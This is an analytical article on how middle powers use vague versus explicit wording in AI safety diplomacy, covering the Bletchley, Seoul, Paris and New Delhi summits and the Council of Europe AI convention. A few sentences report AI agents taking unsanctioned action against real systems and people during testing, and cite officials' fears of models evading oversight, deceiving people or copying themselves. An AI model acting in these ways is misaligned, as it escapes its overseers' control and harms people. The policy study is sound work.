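# Strategic ambiguity and explicit commitments in middle-power AI safety diplomacy

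## Middle powers and the AI safety summits

In middle-power AI safety diplomacy, governments outside the United States and China try to make the most advanced AI systems safer through declarations, laws, treaties and summits. Companies in those two countries build nearly all of these systems. Other governments cannot license or tax most of these companies, but the systems still reach their citizens.

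When a middle power drafts or signs a statement on AI safety, it has to decide how exact the wording should be. Deliberately loose wording, called strategic ambiguity, may attract more signatories and leaves the government room to change course later. An explicit commitment is worded exactly enough that outsiders can check whether the government kept its promise. The dispute is over which approach does more for safety when the state using it doesn't build the technology.

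### Which states count

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. They variously define it by economic and military weight, regional influence, conduct in multilateral bodies, or how a government describes its own country. Writers on AI use the term more narrowly. The policy analyst Anton Leicht applies it to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) considers this too restrictive. That definition excludes Kenya and Nigeria, whose governments are drafting some of the heaviest duties for AI providers among the jurisdictions studied, and Brazil and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several G7 members.

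Their alternative, which defines middle powers by their position in the AI economy, is more useful. A middle power, on this definition, is a state with real diplomatic, market or technical weight that hosts no developer at the AI frontier. In practice, this excludes the United States and China. The United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, leaving roughly a tenth for all other countries, according to a United Nations scientific panel's figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

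France and Canada come close to not counting as middle powers, because France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, which both train and release general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues set the limit at models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same threshold as in California's Senate Bill 53. Published estimates as of July 2026 put both companies below it, so France and Canada remain middle powers, though one large enough training run could change either country's status.

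Britain is harder to classify because Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its head office in London, and a test based strictly on headquarters could exclude Britain from the middle powers. The usual reason for including it is that DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's Californian parent, which ultimately decides what the laboratory trains and releases. But the British parliament could pass a law that binds offices and staff in London, and Singapore has no comparable power over any frontier laboratory. What Britain achieves may therefore be a poor guide to what other middle powers could.

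### Frontier AI and the risks at issue

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments at the first summit adopted a definition of this kind in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which refers to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This definition stays current as the technology advances, but a company can't easily tell in advance whether a model still in training will qualify. Anyone with the training records can check whether a model meets a fixed computing-power threshold like California's, but the threshold becomes outdated as developers find ways to get more capability out of the same computing power.

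The diplomacy mainly concerns three dangers: weapons, cyberattack and loss of human control. Ministers who met in Seoul in 2024 described two of them fairly concretely, in a statement that Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduced with *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They said a model might give real help to non-state groups trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or might escape human oversight by getting around its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. At the first summit, governments had already named cybersecurity and biotechnology as the fields that worried them most.

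Loss of control was the most speculative of these risks in 2023, but it is less speculative now. According to Schwab and colleagues, in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported nineteen events over ten test runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people, and two frontier developers published similar accounts that month. They also explain why a government far from any AI laboratory has reason to care what happens inside one. Training determines a model's dangerous capabilities, and every product later built on the model inherits them, so a regulator who examines only the product can act only after those capabilities are in place.

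### The instruments

Governments have used several instruments against these risks, including declarations and treaties. A declaration is a joint statement of views or intentions that no court can enforce. A government joins by letting the host add its name to a list. A treaty is binding under international law on the states that ratify it. The main AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024. Eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate it, none of them African.

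Domestic law binds companies and people within a state's jurisdiction and is usually enforced by fines. The European Union is not a state, but its AI Act works the same way, and it puts extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models that carry systemic risk. A voluntary company pledge is a developer's public promise to behave in a certain way, with no legal penalty for breaking it. The best-known examples are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit.

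An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain launched the first in 2023, and the government told the UK Parliament that it was meant to build the public sector's own capacity for safety testing and research. The United States announced one at the same time. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their authority is mostly limited to testing. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions and found that almost no evaluation body had the power to act on its findings.

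### The summits so far

Since 2023, middle-power diplomacy on AI safety has been most visible at a series of international summits. Four have taken place, and Switzerland will host the fifth.

| Summit | Date | Host | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Yes | Yes |
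| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair | Leaders' declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' statement: 27 countries and the EU | Yes (both) | No (neither) |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; some counts give 61 countries | No | Yes |
| New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | India | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | Yes | Yes |
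| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | Not yet held | – | – |

The number of endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration kept growing after its release. It had 88 when the text came out on 21 February, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Three days later, the Indian news agency IANS put the total at 91 in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. The fullest list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has 92 names, including the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Colombia seems to have joined last, since it is missing from an intermediate list of 89 in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) and IANS did not name it among the late arrivals.

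Counts of the Paris signatories vary. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published a list of 58 countries, while TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025) and Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* both give 61. Late joiners probably account for this difference too. The sources are consistent on the most important point, which is that China signed and the United States and Britain did not.

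The number of endorsers grew from 28 countries to 90 in a little over two years, but much of that growth may reflect wider invitations rather than growing consensus. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, contrasts the first summit, a closed event about AI risks, with India's, which was open to 300,000 people. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Seoul reused the Bletchley invitation list but included China only in the ministers' meeting. China's absence from the leaders' declaration is therefore weak evidence of its view of the wording. Its absence from the ministers' statement, which the law firm Freshfields also noted, is better evidence because China was invited to that meeting.

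The summits' focus changed along with the guest list. Brookings describes a shift from safety at the first two summits to "action" in Paris, and then to the spread and use of AI in New Delhi. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications announced "Bridging Innovation and Trust" as Geneva's theme in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), and Swissinfo reported that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

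The series also has competition. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other nations signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. In July all 193 members of the United Nations took part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva, and 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Tanner and colleagues take these events as a sign of a widening divide between the United States and China. The range of forums also means that a middle power that refuses to sign one text, or signs a weak one, usually has other chances to take part.

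### Better for whom, and compared with what

A declaration can serve the government that signs it without making anyone safer. Fortune reported that many people hoped the New Delhi summit would give middle powers a credible way to shape AI and keep the gains from going mainly to a few American and Chinese companies. Those are reasonable goals, but they concern who benefits from AI rather than how safe it is. The same split between benefits and safety appeared in the consultations before the UN dialogue. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

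A vague text that attracts investment or earns goodwill in Washington may be a success by a government's own standards and still have no effect on whether a model helps someone build a weapon. Whether ambiguity or commitment advances *safety* depends on how it affects the people exposed to the risk, wherever they live and whether or not their government signed. National advantage still matters indirectly, because governments tend to drop policies that harm their interests too much.

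The success of a summit is also hard to measure. Signatures are the easiest evidence to count but the weakest, since a government gives up little by endorsing a text that requires little of it. Changes in developers' conduct are much better evidence, such as a company running a test it would otherwise have skipped, holding back a release, or letting in outside evaluators. But these changes are hard to attribute to a summit, because companies also answer to customers, staff and American law. A company that publishes a safety policy after a summit may have planned to publish it anyway.

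Everyone wants to reduce risk, but almost nobody can observe whether it has fallen. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, logged 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. Schwab and colleagues treat this rise as only an indication. It could reflect worse systems, wider use or better reporting. The gravest dangers are even harder to measure, because a catastrophe that hasn't happened can't be counted. The UN's scientific panel warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Developers' conduct is therefore the best available measure, and signatures are a weak indication of future conduct. Any claim about risk has to rest on an argument about what developers' conduct prevents.

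It is fairer to compare a declaration with what the same officials could have done with the same effort, such as a stricter text among fewer states, a law at home, or more money for a testing institute, than with no text at all. Almost any declaration looks worthwhile next to no text, because it takes little effort and keeps officials talking to each other. Experts disagree about how good the alternatives are. Schwab and colleagues argue that states can close gaps in their own law before there is any international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit. If they are right, states that wait for broad agreement leave those gaps open longer than necessary. Leicht is much more sceptical of law aimed at frontier developers. He considers the EU's enforcement against them politically fragile, and would have middle powers govern how people deploy AI instead.

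A text can be both vague and binding, although the two are often mistakenly treated as opposites. It can have legal consequences even when it is hard to tell what it requires. Across the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments never defined general-purpose AI. The definitions appeared mostly in guidance and strategy papers, "where precision carries the least consequence". A missing definition isn't always a fault, since a law about software in general may apply to a frontier model without naming it. But a developer may be unable to tell whether the law's duties cover the model itself or only the products that other firms build on it.

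The reverse combination also exists. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The scheme is optional but has a time limit that anyone can check. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not specify what officials should evaluate in those 30 days, beyond whether a model falls under the scheme.

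## What makes a commitment vague or explicit

A promise's legal force and its wording have to be judged separately, because a law can be vague and a voluntary scheme precise. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) calls these two properties obligation and precision, and adds a third, delegation, which is the authority of outsiders to apply the promise. Each can be high, low or anywhere in between.

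### Obligation, precision and delegation

Obligation is how far a commitment binds a state in law. A state that breaks a binding promise owes reparation to any state it injures. It also has to defend itself by arguing about the text and its exceptions, and can't just say that its interests have changed. Precision is how clearly the wording defines the conduct required. The most precise commitments leave only narrow questions of interpretation, while the vaguest make it impossible to tell whether a state has complied. Delegation is how much authority states give a third party, such as a court or an international agency, to interpret the rules, settle disputes or write further rules.

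The invented clauses below start from a weak promise to test AI models and then strengthen one property at a time.

| Invented clause | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Governments intend to test frontier models appropriately before release." | Low | Low | Low |
| The same sentence in a ratified treaty, with "shall" in place of "intend to" | High | Low | Low |
| "Governments intend to test every model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations for at least 30 days before release." | Low | High | Low |
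| "Governments intend to test frontier models appropriately before release, and a joint expert panel will decide what is appropriate." | Low | Low | Moderate |

Only the clause with the 30-day test is an explicit commitment, although it is not binding. The treaty clause is vague enough that a government could run a test for an hour and claim that this was appropriate.

Abbott and colleagues observed that real judicial power almost never accompanies a weak obligation, so the expert panel in the table would probably only advise. Vague wording can also weaken the obligation itself. According to the US State Department's manual, very general undertakings with no criteria for performance often indicate that the parties did not mean to bind themselves. Some treaties are softer than their form suggests for other reasons. The UN climate convention requires action on emissions, but only after each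 party has considered its own "development priorities, objectives, and circumstances".

Delegation matters most when the wording is vague. The American Sherman Act bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade", which could mean almost anything, but courts have set precise precedents about what it covers. Without a court, states usually interpret for themselves the vague rules meant to restrain them. But when a strong court will interpret the rule, a government that wants to keep its freedom may prefer exact wording. At the 1998 conference that created the International Criminal Court, the United States asked for "clear, precise, and specific definitions" of each crime to limit the court's authority. For this reason, *The Concept of Legalization* and a later article, *The Concept of International Delegation*, both treat precision as a possible sign of weak delegation.

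A treaty that sets an exact number also needs to delegate the power to change it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for AI treaties and found computing thresholds from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Any such threshold would soon cover the wrong models without regular revision, a job the EU's AI Act gives to the EU AI Office.

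A precise, binding rule can still require very little. A treaty duty to test each model for one hour would score highly on both measures and be nearly useless. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left strictness and compliance out of their definitions, and they gave an example in which the vaguer rule has more effect. Drivers who normally travel at 50 miles an hour may slow down at a sign that reads "drive slowly", but a limit of 55 would change nothing. They still thought vague rules generally have less effect, because people interpret them in their own favour.

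They did not conclude that harder law is always better, and cited a companion article by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, for the argument that softer arrangements may best accommodate states with different interests. Soft law is easier to agree on and lets a government keep more of its independence. It also lets states learn about a problem before they commit to a solution, which is an advantage with a technology that changes as fast as AI.

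### Three kinds of ambiguity

These measures describe commitments, but "strategic ambiguity" can also refer to how a government behaves. Constructive ambiguity, hedging and calculated ambiguity work differently, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

Constructive ambiguity is wording that parties who disagree can all accept because each can read it in its own way. Suppose one government wants to ban any model that fails a safety test and another opposes all bans. Both could sign a promise to take "effective action" after a failed test, and both may know that they are postponing the dispute. If a model does fail, however, the wording gives no guidance on what to do.

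A state hedges when it keeps its alignment or policy open to avoid being tied to one great power. Hedging concerns a state's relationships and doesn't require vague wording. A government could sign a precise agreement on model testing with Washington and an equally precise one on safety research with Beijing. It is therefore risky to infer from a declaration's wording alone that a state such as South Korea or Singapore is hedging.

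Calculated ambiguity means influencing others by keeping them unsure what a state possesses or how it will respond. The familiar examples involve nuclear weapons, but a middle power with a large market could try something similar by refusing to say which test results would lead it to block a model. A cautious developer might then leave a wide margin of safety, while a bolder one might bet that the government would never act. The tactic works only if developers believe that the government can and will block a model. Vague summit declarations rely on constructive ambiguity, which needs no such threat, so a success in nuclear deterrence is weak evidence that they work.

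### Was the vagueness deliberate?

Secrecy, silence and drafting errors can look like strategic ambiguity. A secret agreement may be precise, but outsiders can't read it. A declaration is silent on models anyone can download if it never mentions them, which leaves no wording to interpret. Drafting errors create a double meaning that nobody wanted, often because of haste or translation.

Indecision is the hardest explanation to rule out. A government whose ministries can't agree on AI policy will make the same noncommittal statements as one that is hedging, and its officials have good reason to describe this vagueness as strategy afterwards. If indecision was the cause, the government should start to speak clearly once its ministries agree, whereas a hedging government should stay vague even when others ask it directly. Internal papers would be better evidence, but they rarely become public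 while the policy is still in force.

The best evidence that a shared text is deliberately vague is usually an earlier draft. If negotiators had exact wording in front of them and replaced it with something looser, they probably meant to. Their own explanations also help, especially any written at the time, as does exact wording elsewhere in the document, which shows that they could draft precisely. Parties tend to correct accidental vagueness once somebody points it out, so vagueness that remains after that is more likely to be deliberate.

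Abbott and colleagues, again citing Abbott and Snidal, held that imprecise treaty language is generally a deliberate choice rather than a failure of drafting. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but it doesn't show whether the vague wording in a particular treaty was deliberate, or what the motive was. Negotiators may choose general wording because they disagree, which is constructive ambiguity, or because they agree but can't predict the situations their rule will apply to.

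### Binding or not, precise or vague

The table below leaves out delegation and sorts some real instruments by the other two measures.

| | Precise | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987); the EU AI Act's computing threshold | Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985); Council of Europe AI convention (2024), once in force |
| **Not binding** | Helsinki Final Act (1975); the 30-day limit in the American model-access scheme (2026) | Bletchley Declaration (2023) |

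The parties to the Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, spelled out in some detail what they expected of each other. But they specified that nobody could register it with the United Nations as a treaty, which showed that they did not intend it to bind them. Under the AI Act, the EU treats a general-purpose model as carrying systemic risk if its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Seoul company pledges belong in the bottom row but fit neither column well, because they set a date for publishing safety policies but let each company choose its own risk thresholds.

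Almost no commitments on frontier AI are both binding and precise. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions and found none outside the EU that binds model developers to evaluate their models.

Agreements can move between categories over time. The Vienna Convention bound its parties to protect the ozone layer, but mostly in general, encouraging language. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added detailed rules. Supporters of vague AI agreements can fairly cite this sequence, but vague agreements don't always become more detailed. Abbott and colleagues noted that the international whaling regime stayed at about the same level of legalization even as its content changed.

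Leaving out delegation hides an important difference among binding but vague treaties. The original competition rules of the European Economic Community were binding and mostly vague, like the Vienna Convention. But European judges and officials had the authority to interpret them, and over time developed a detailed body of law. Without such authority, a vague treaty depends much more on its parties' goodwill.

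### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Framework Convention of 2024 is the hardest instrument to classify. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The convention requires parties to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its duties on risk assessment and testing could apply to frontier models, though it doesn't single them out.

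The Council of Europe's AI treaty (2024) uses the word "shall" throughout, but what parties must do is much less clear. Article 1 requires "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures". According to the *Explanatory Report* (Council of Europe, 2024), these could include non-binding guidance and industry self-regulation, and existing law might be enough. A government that considered its current law sufficient could ratify the treaty and change almost nothing.

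#### Private companies

Each party must apply the treaty's provisions to public authorities and the contractors acting for them. For all other private actors, including AI developers, Article 3 requires only that a party "address risks and impacts" in keeping with the treaty's purpose. A government can do this by applying the treaty's main chapters to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the drafters, such measures may be voluntary and need not involve new legislation.

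This is flexibility more than constructive ambiguity, because each government has to declare which option it has chosen. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists three such declarations. Norway will apply the main chapters to companies, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will apply the chapters through its AI Act. The European Commission (2025) had proposed implementing the treaty only through the AI Act and, where relevant, other EU law. The treaty therefore seems to add little to what companies in the EU already have to do.

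Outsiders can tell from the declarations which route a government has taken, but not whether "other appropriate measures" would ever restrain a developer. A government may also amend its declaration at any time.

#### Exemptions and safety duties

A party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests. Those activities must still respect international law, and the drafters noted that the treaty still covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. A government could therefore keep some of the most dangerous uses of AI, such as cyberattack, outside the treaty.

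The exemption for research may matter even more for frontier safety. The treaty doesn't apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Dangerous capabilities arise during training, and AI agents have already acted against real systems while developers were testing them. An incident like this might bring the testing back under the treaty, but the text leaves this unclear. The drafters added that once a system is released, its design and development should in principle comply as well, but by then the testing has already happened.

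The duties most relevant to safety contain similar qualifications. Parties must "require, where appropriate, testing of artificial intelligence systems" before first use, but the text does not specify which systems or tests. They must also "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses, which a government can do by deciding that no ban is needed.

#### Who decides what "appropriate" means

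No court is assigned to interpret the treaty. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or "any other peaceful means of their choice". A Conference of the Parties, made up of their representatives, can recommend interpretations. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining and must set up an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. This is low delegation on Abbott and colleagues' scale, and it means that the governments the vague terms are supposed to bind mostly decide what those terms mean. A party can leave on three months' notice without giving a reason.

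There is still a case for the treaty. Under the general law of treaties, governments must interpret its words in good faith and by their ordinary meaning, so "appropriate" can't mean just anything. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis, suggests that the treaty's principles could guide the development of human rights standards, which would give them influence beyond the treaty's own weak mechanisms. A number would also be harder to keep current than general wording, because an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. The preamble expressly allows for further instruments on specific issues, so more detailed agreements could follow this one, as happened with ozone. These are only possibilities so far, and Abbott and colleagues themselves considered it an open question whether binding form changes much in practice without strong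 delegation.

#### A deliberate choice

There is unusually good evidence that the vagueness was deliberate. The drafters wrote that the treaty's principles were "purposefully drafted at a high level of generality" so that states could apply them flexibly as circumstances changed. They also said they intentionally avoided listing the activities the treaty covers, since these might change with the technology. They were precise when they wanted to be, as in the rules on reporting and entry into force.

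The earlier drafts support the same conclusion. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) shows competing versions of a preamble clause. One called for AI that was "lawful, ethical, non-discriminatory, accountable, safe and transparent", and another included "technical robustness and safety". Both remained in the December draft reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The final preamble refers only to "fostering trustworthiness". A preamble creates no duties, and most of the listed qualities have their own articles in the final text, but safety does not. The closest are an article on reliability and one on "safe innovation", which encourages governments to set up controlled testing environments.

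The drafters gave rapid change and the diversity of national legal systems as their reasons. The competing drafts suggest that disagreement mattered too, so the text probably contains both constructive ambiguity and ordinary caution about the future. Drafting error is a poor explanation for wording this consistent. When the French text did need correcting, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers approved the change in April 2025, within eight months of the treaty's opening for signature.

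#### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty is not yet in force. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the EU and the United States, but signing doesn't bind them to the treaty's duties. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and no other ratification appears to have followed by early December. Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the remaining four must come from member states. The treaty can't enter into force before 2027 because a waiting period of at least three months follows the fifth ratification.

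| Country | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Signed 5 September 2024; not ratified |
| Canada | Signed 11 February 2025; not ratified |
| South Korea | Not a signatory |
| Singapore | Not a signatory |

Britain signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature, and Canada signed during the Paris summit. Neither has accepted the treaty's obligations, more than two years after Britain signed and nearly two years after Canada did.

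South Korea and Singapore are not eligible to sign the treaty, so their absence is not evidence that either country is hedging. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the non-member states that helped negotiate the treaty can sign it, and neither country took part in the negotiations. Other states can join only by invitation after the treaty enters into force, and every existing party has to agree.

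## How vague wording affects who signs: Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi

The Council of Europe's drafters kept their treaty general partly so that countries with different legal systems could join it. The hosts of the AI summits had a harder job, because the two governments that mattered most, the United States and China, are rivals. Supporters of constructive ambiguity argue that loose wording can win over both, and that it leads to exact commitments later. Their argument has three premises:

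1. Rival powers will not sign precise limits on frontier AI, but they will sign a text that each can read in its own way.
2. A shared text creates a forum in which they keep meeting.
3. Over time, the forum produces more precise commitments.

If all of this is true, a middle power that insists on exact wording at the start will lose the great powers' participation and, eventually, the chance to agree on exact wording. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, similarly describes Bletchley as the start of "an iterative process of consensus-building". But the argument fails if any of its premises is false. For example, if a forum never gets past general statements, its regular meetings would add little to middle powers' safety.

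### The wording of the Bletchley Declaration

In the boldest passage of the Bletchley Declaration, governments including those of China and the United States accepted that the most advanced models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They also accepted that nobody fully understands what these models can do. *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, an early forum thread, noted that the text did not mention an AI takeover. The writer gave the wording "maybe B+" and was more impressed by the list of countries.

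Governments were much more cautious about what they would do. The verbs they chose show this fairly clearly.

| Verb | Uses | What governments applied it to |
|---|---|---|
| "resolve" | 4 | Working together, stepping up cooperation, supporting a research network, continuing dialogue and research |
| "affirm" | 5 | Beliefs, such as that AI should be safe and that frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety |
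| "encourage" | 1 | Openness from "all relevant actors" about how they plan to handle harmful capabilities |

"Resolve" is the closest of these verbs to a promise, and governments used it only for cooperation, talks and research. They affirmed that developers should test their models and encouraged them to be open about their plans, but did not promise to make them do either.

The drafters also used "as appropriate" three times and "where appropriate" twice. The most important use is in the sentence on frontier risks, where governments resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". They promised unconditionally to study the risks, but each government could decide whether to act on them. The drafters also added twice that approaches might vary with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

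Even the list of countries supporting the Bletchley Declaration is headed "The countries represented were", which describes attendance rather than consent. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), however, records that the countries attending "agreed to" the declaration, and *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) describes all 28 as having signed it. There is no reason to doubt that they consented. But the original list includes every country that attended and no others, so the decision that mattered may have been whether to attend.

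### What China and the United States could each accept

Neither the United States nor China had to change its policy. The United States had issued an executive order on AI just before the summit, and China had its own governance framework. Because the declaration allowed for national circumstances, both governments could present their existing policies as what they had agreed to do.

The best example of constructive ambiguity is "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", a phrase governments used four times to describe where they should cooperate. The only examples they named were future AI safety summits. A Chinese official could take the phrase to mean mainly the United Nations, and an American official could take it to mean the G7 or Washington's own partnerships. Later events showed that this difference was real. China proposed a new world organisation for AI, while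 the White House complained of an "atmosphere of fear" at the UN's dialogue on AI governance. There was probably no such disagreement over the wording "as appropriate act", because both governments understood that each would make its own decisions.

Bletchley also provides limited evidence on whether more exact wording loses signatures. On the second day, a smaller group of leaders, which did not include China's, agreed on a further statement backing state-led safety tests of the next generation of models before release. That is more specific than anything in the declaration. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* reports that the same leaders met again at Seoul, in the meeting that left China out.

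The testing plan fits the argument for ambiguity, which predicts that a more exact text will have fewer supporters. But the host chose who attended that session, so China's absence doesn't show that it would have refused. The plan was also not very strict, because countries committed themselves only "depending on their circumstances". No summit declaration has included a precise limit on frontier models, so the summits don't show whether Washington and Beijing would both reject one. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties with exact numerical limits, which suggests that rivalry alone doesn't rule out such an agreement.

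### Paris: a vague text without Washington or London

The Paris statement's vague wording was not enough to bring rivals together. China signed the statement, but the United States and Britain did not, even though it bound nobody and its priorities included making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".

The United States gave no immediate reason for not signing the Paris statement, according to Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025), a Press Association story, cited reports that American officials disliked the wording, which included references to "sustainable and inclusive AI". At the summit, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, although the statement imposed none. He also called for AI that helps workers instead of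 replacing them, and the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* noted that the statement contained similar commitments.

The Americans therefore seem to have objected more to the statement's topics, and perhaps to its support for a UN dialogue, than to any specific obligation. The change of president also matters, because Donald Trump had taken office three weeks earlier and his administration might well have refused the Bletchley text too.

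#### Britain's reasons

The British government said it agreed with much of the statement but that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance. It also wanted more on the "harder questions around national security". Five months later, the minister Twycross (2025) gave the same explanation in almost the same words when writing to a member of the House of Lords.

Taken at face value, Britain's complaint is evidence against constructive ambiguity, because vague wording lost the hosts a signatory that wanted something stronger. The text partly supports the complaint. The only risk that signatories promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity", and they did not mention weapons, cyberattack or loss of control. A note above the statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), limited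 it to civil uses of AI. But that limit can hardly have been the problem, since the note described it as the approach of previous summits, the first of which Britain had hosted.

Other British explanations were less specific. The minister responsible for AI said there were areas "we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025, *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*), which is a different objection from finding the text unclear. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

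The rival explanation is that Britain followed Washington. Figueiredo and Hersey reported this speculation on the day, and the British trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Britain also had reason to avoid a quarrel with Trump, who had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium. The government denied the link. "This isn't about the US," a Downing Street spokesman said. The Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* quoted another statement that officials were "not aware of the US reasons or position".

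Britain's conduct a year later is more informative than these statements. It endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which, like the Paris text, did not address national security. The declaration did not mention governance at all, so Britain could not have complained that it was unclear on the subject, but the government's concern about national security should still have applied. The United States also endorsed the declaration, so the two countries have made the same choice at all four summits. Close allies often agree without one following the other, but the wish to stay close to Washington was probably part of the reason Britain refused to sign in Paris.

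### New Delhi: both great powers endorse

The New Delhi Declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". Six times, governments merely "take note" of an initiative, such as a charter on wider access to AI or a playbook on training workers. They came closest to the concerns of Bletchley when they agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". At Bletchley, governments had called a better understanding of the risks, and of how to address them, "especially urgent".

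A day before the declaration came out, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" holds back competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy, and he warned against international efforts that are "purely symbolic". The United States then endorsed the declaration, which imposed no obligations on it. Brookings suggested that the endorsement might show some American openness to voluntary cooperation.

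The Paris statement was also vague and non-binding, so vague wording alone does not explain why the United States signed in New Delhi after declining to in Paris. The two texts also covered different subjects. The words "governance", "inclusive" and "sustainable" appear in the Paris statement but not in the New Delhi declaration, which refers instead to "respecting national sovereignty". The United States also had other reasons to please India. On the eve of the declaration's release, the two countries signed a joint statement favouring an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", and during the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains.

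China's endorsement probably took little effort. The summit overlapped with the Lunar New Year, and one participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent".

#### The hosts and their critics

The Indian government presented the result as a success for cooperation. The state broadcaster's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026) reported a "broad-based global consensus" on using AI for growth and social good. On the day the text was due, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said it had more than 70 signatories and he hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*.

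By then the wording had been fixed for some time. A draft circulated on 10 February, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), differs from the final version only in small corrections. The hosts used the extra day to collect signatories, and they had little reason to strengthen the text at that stage because any new demand might have driven some away.

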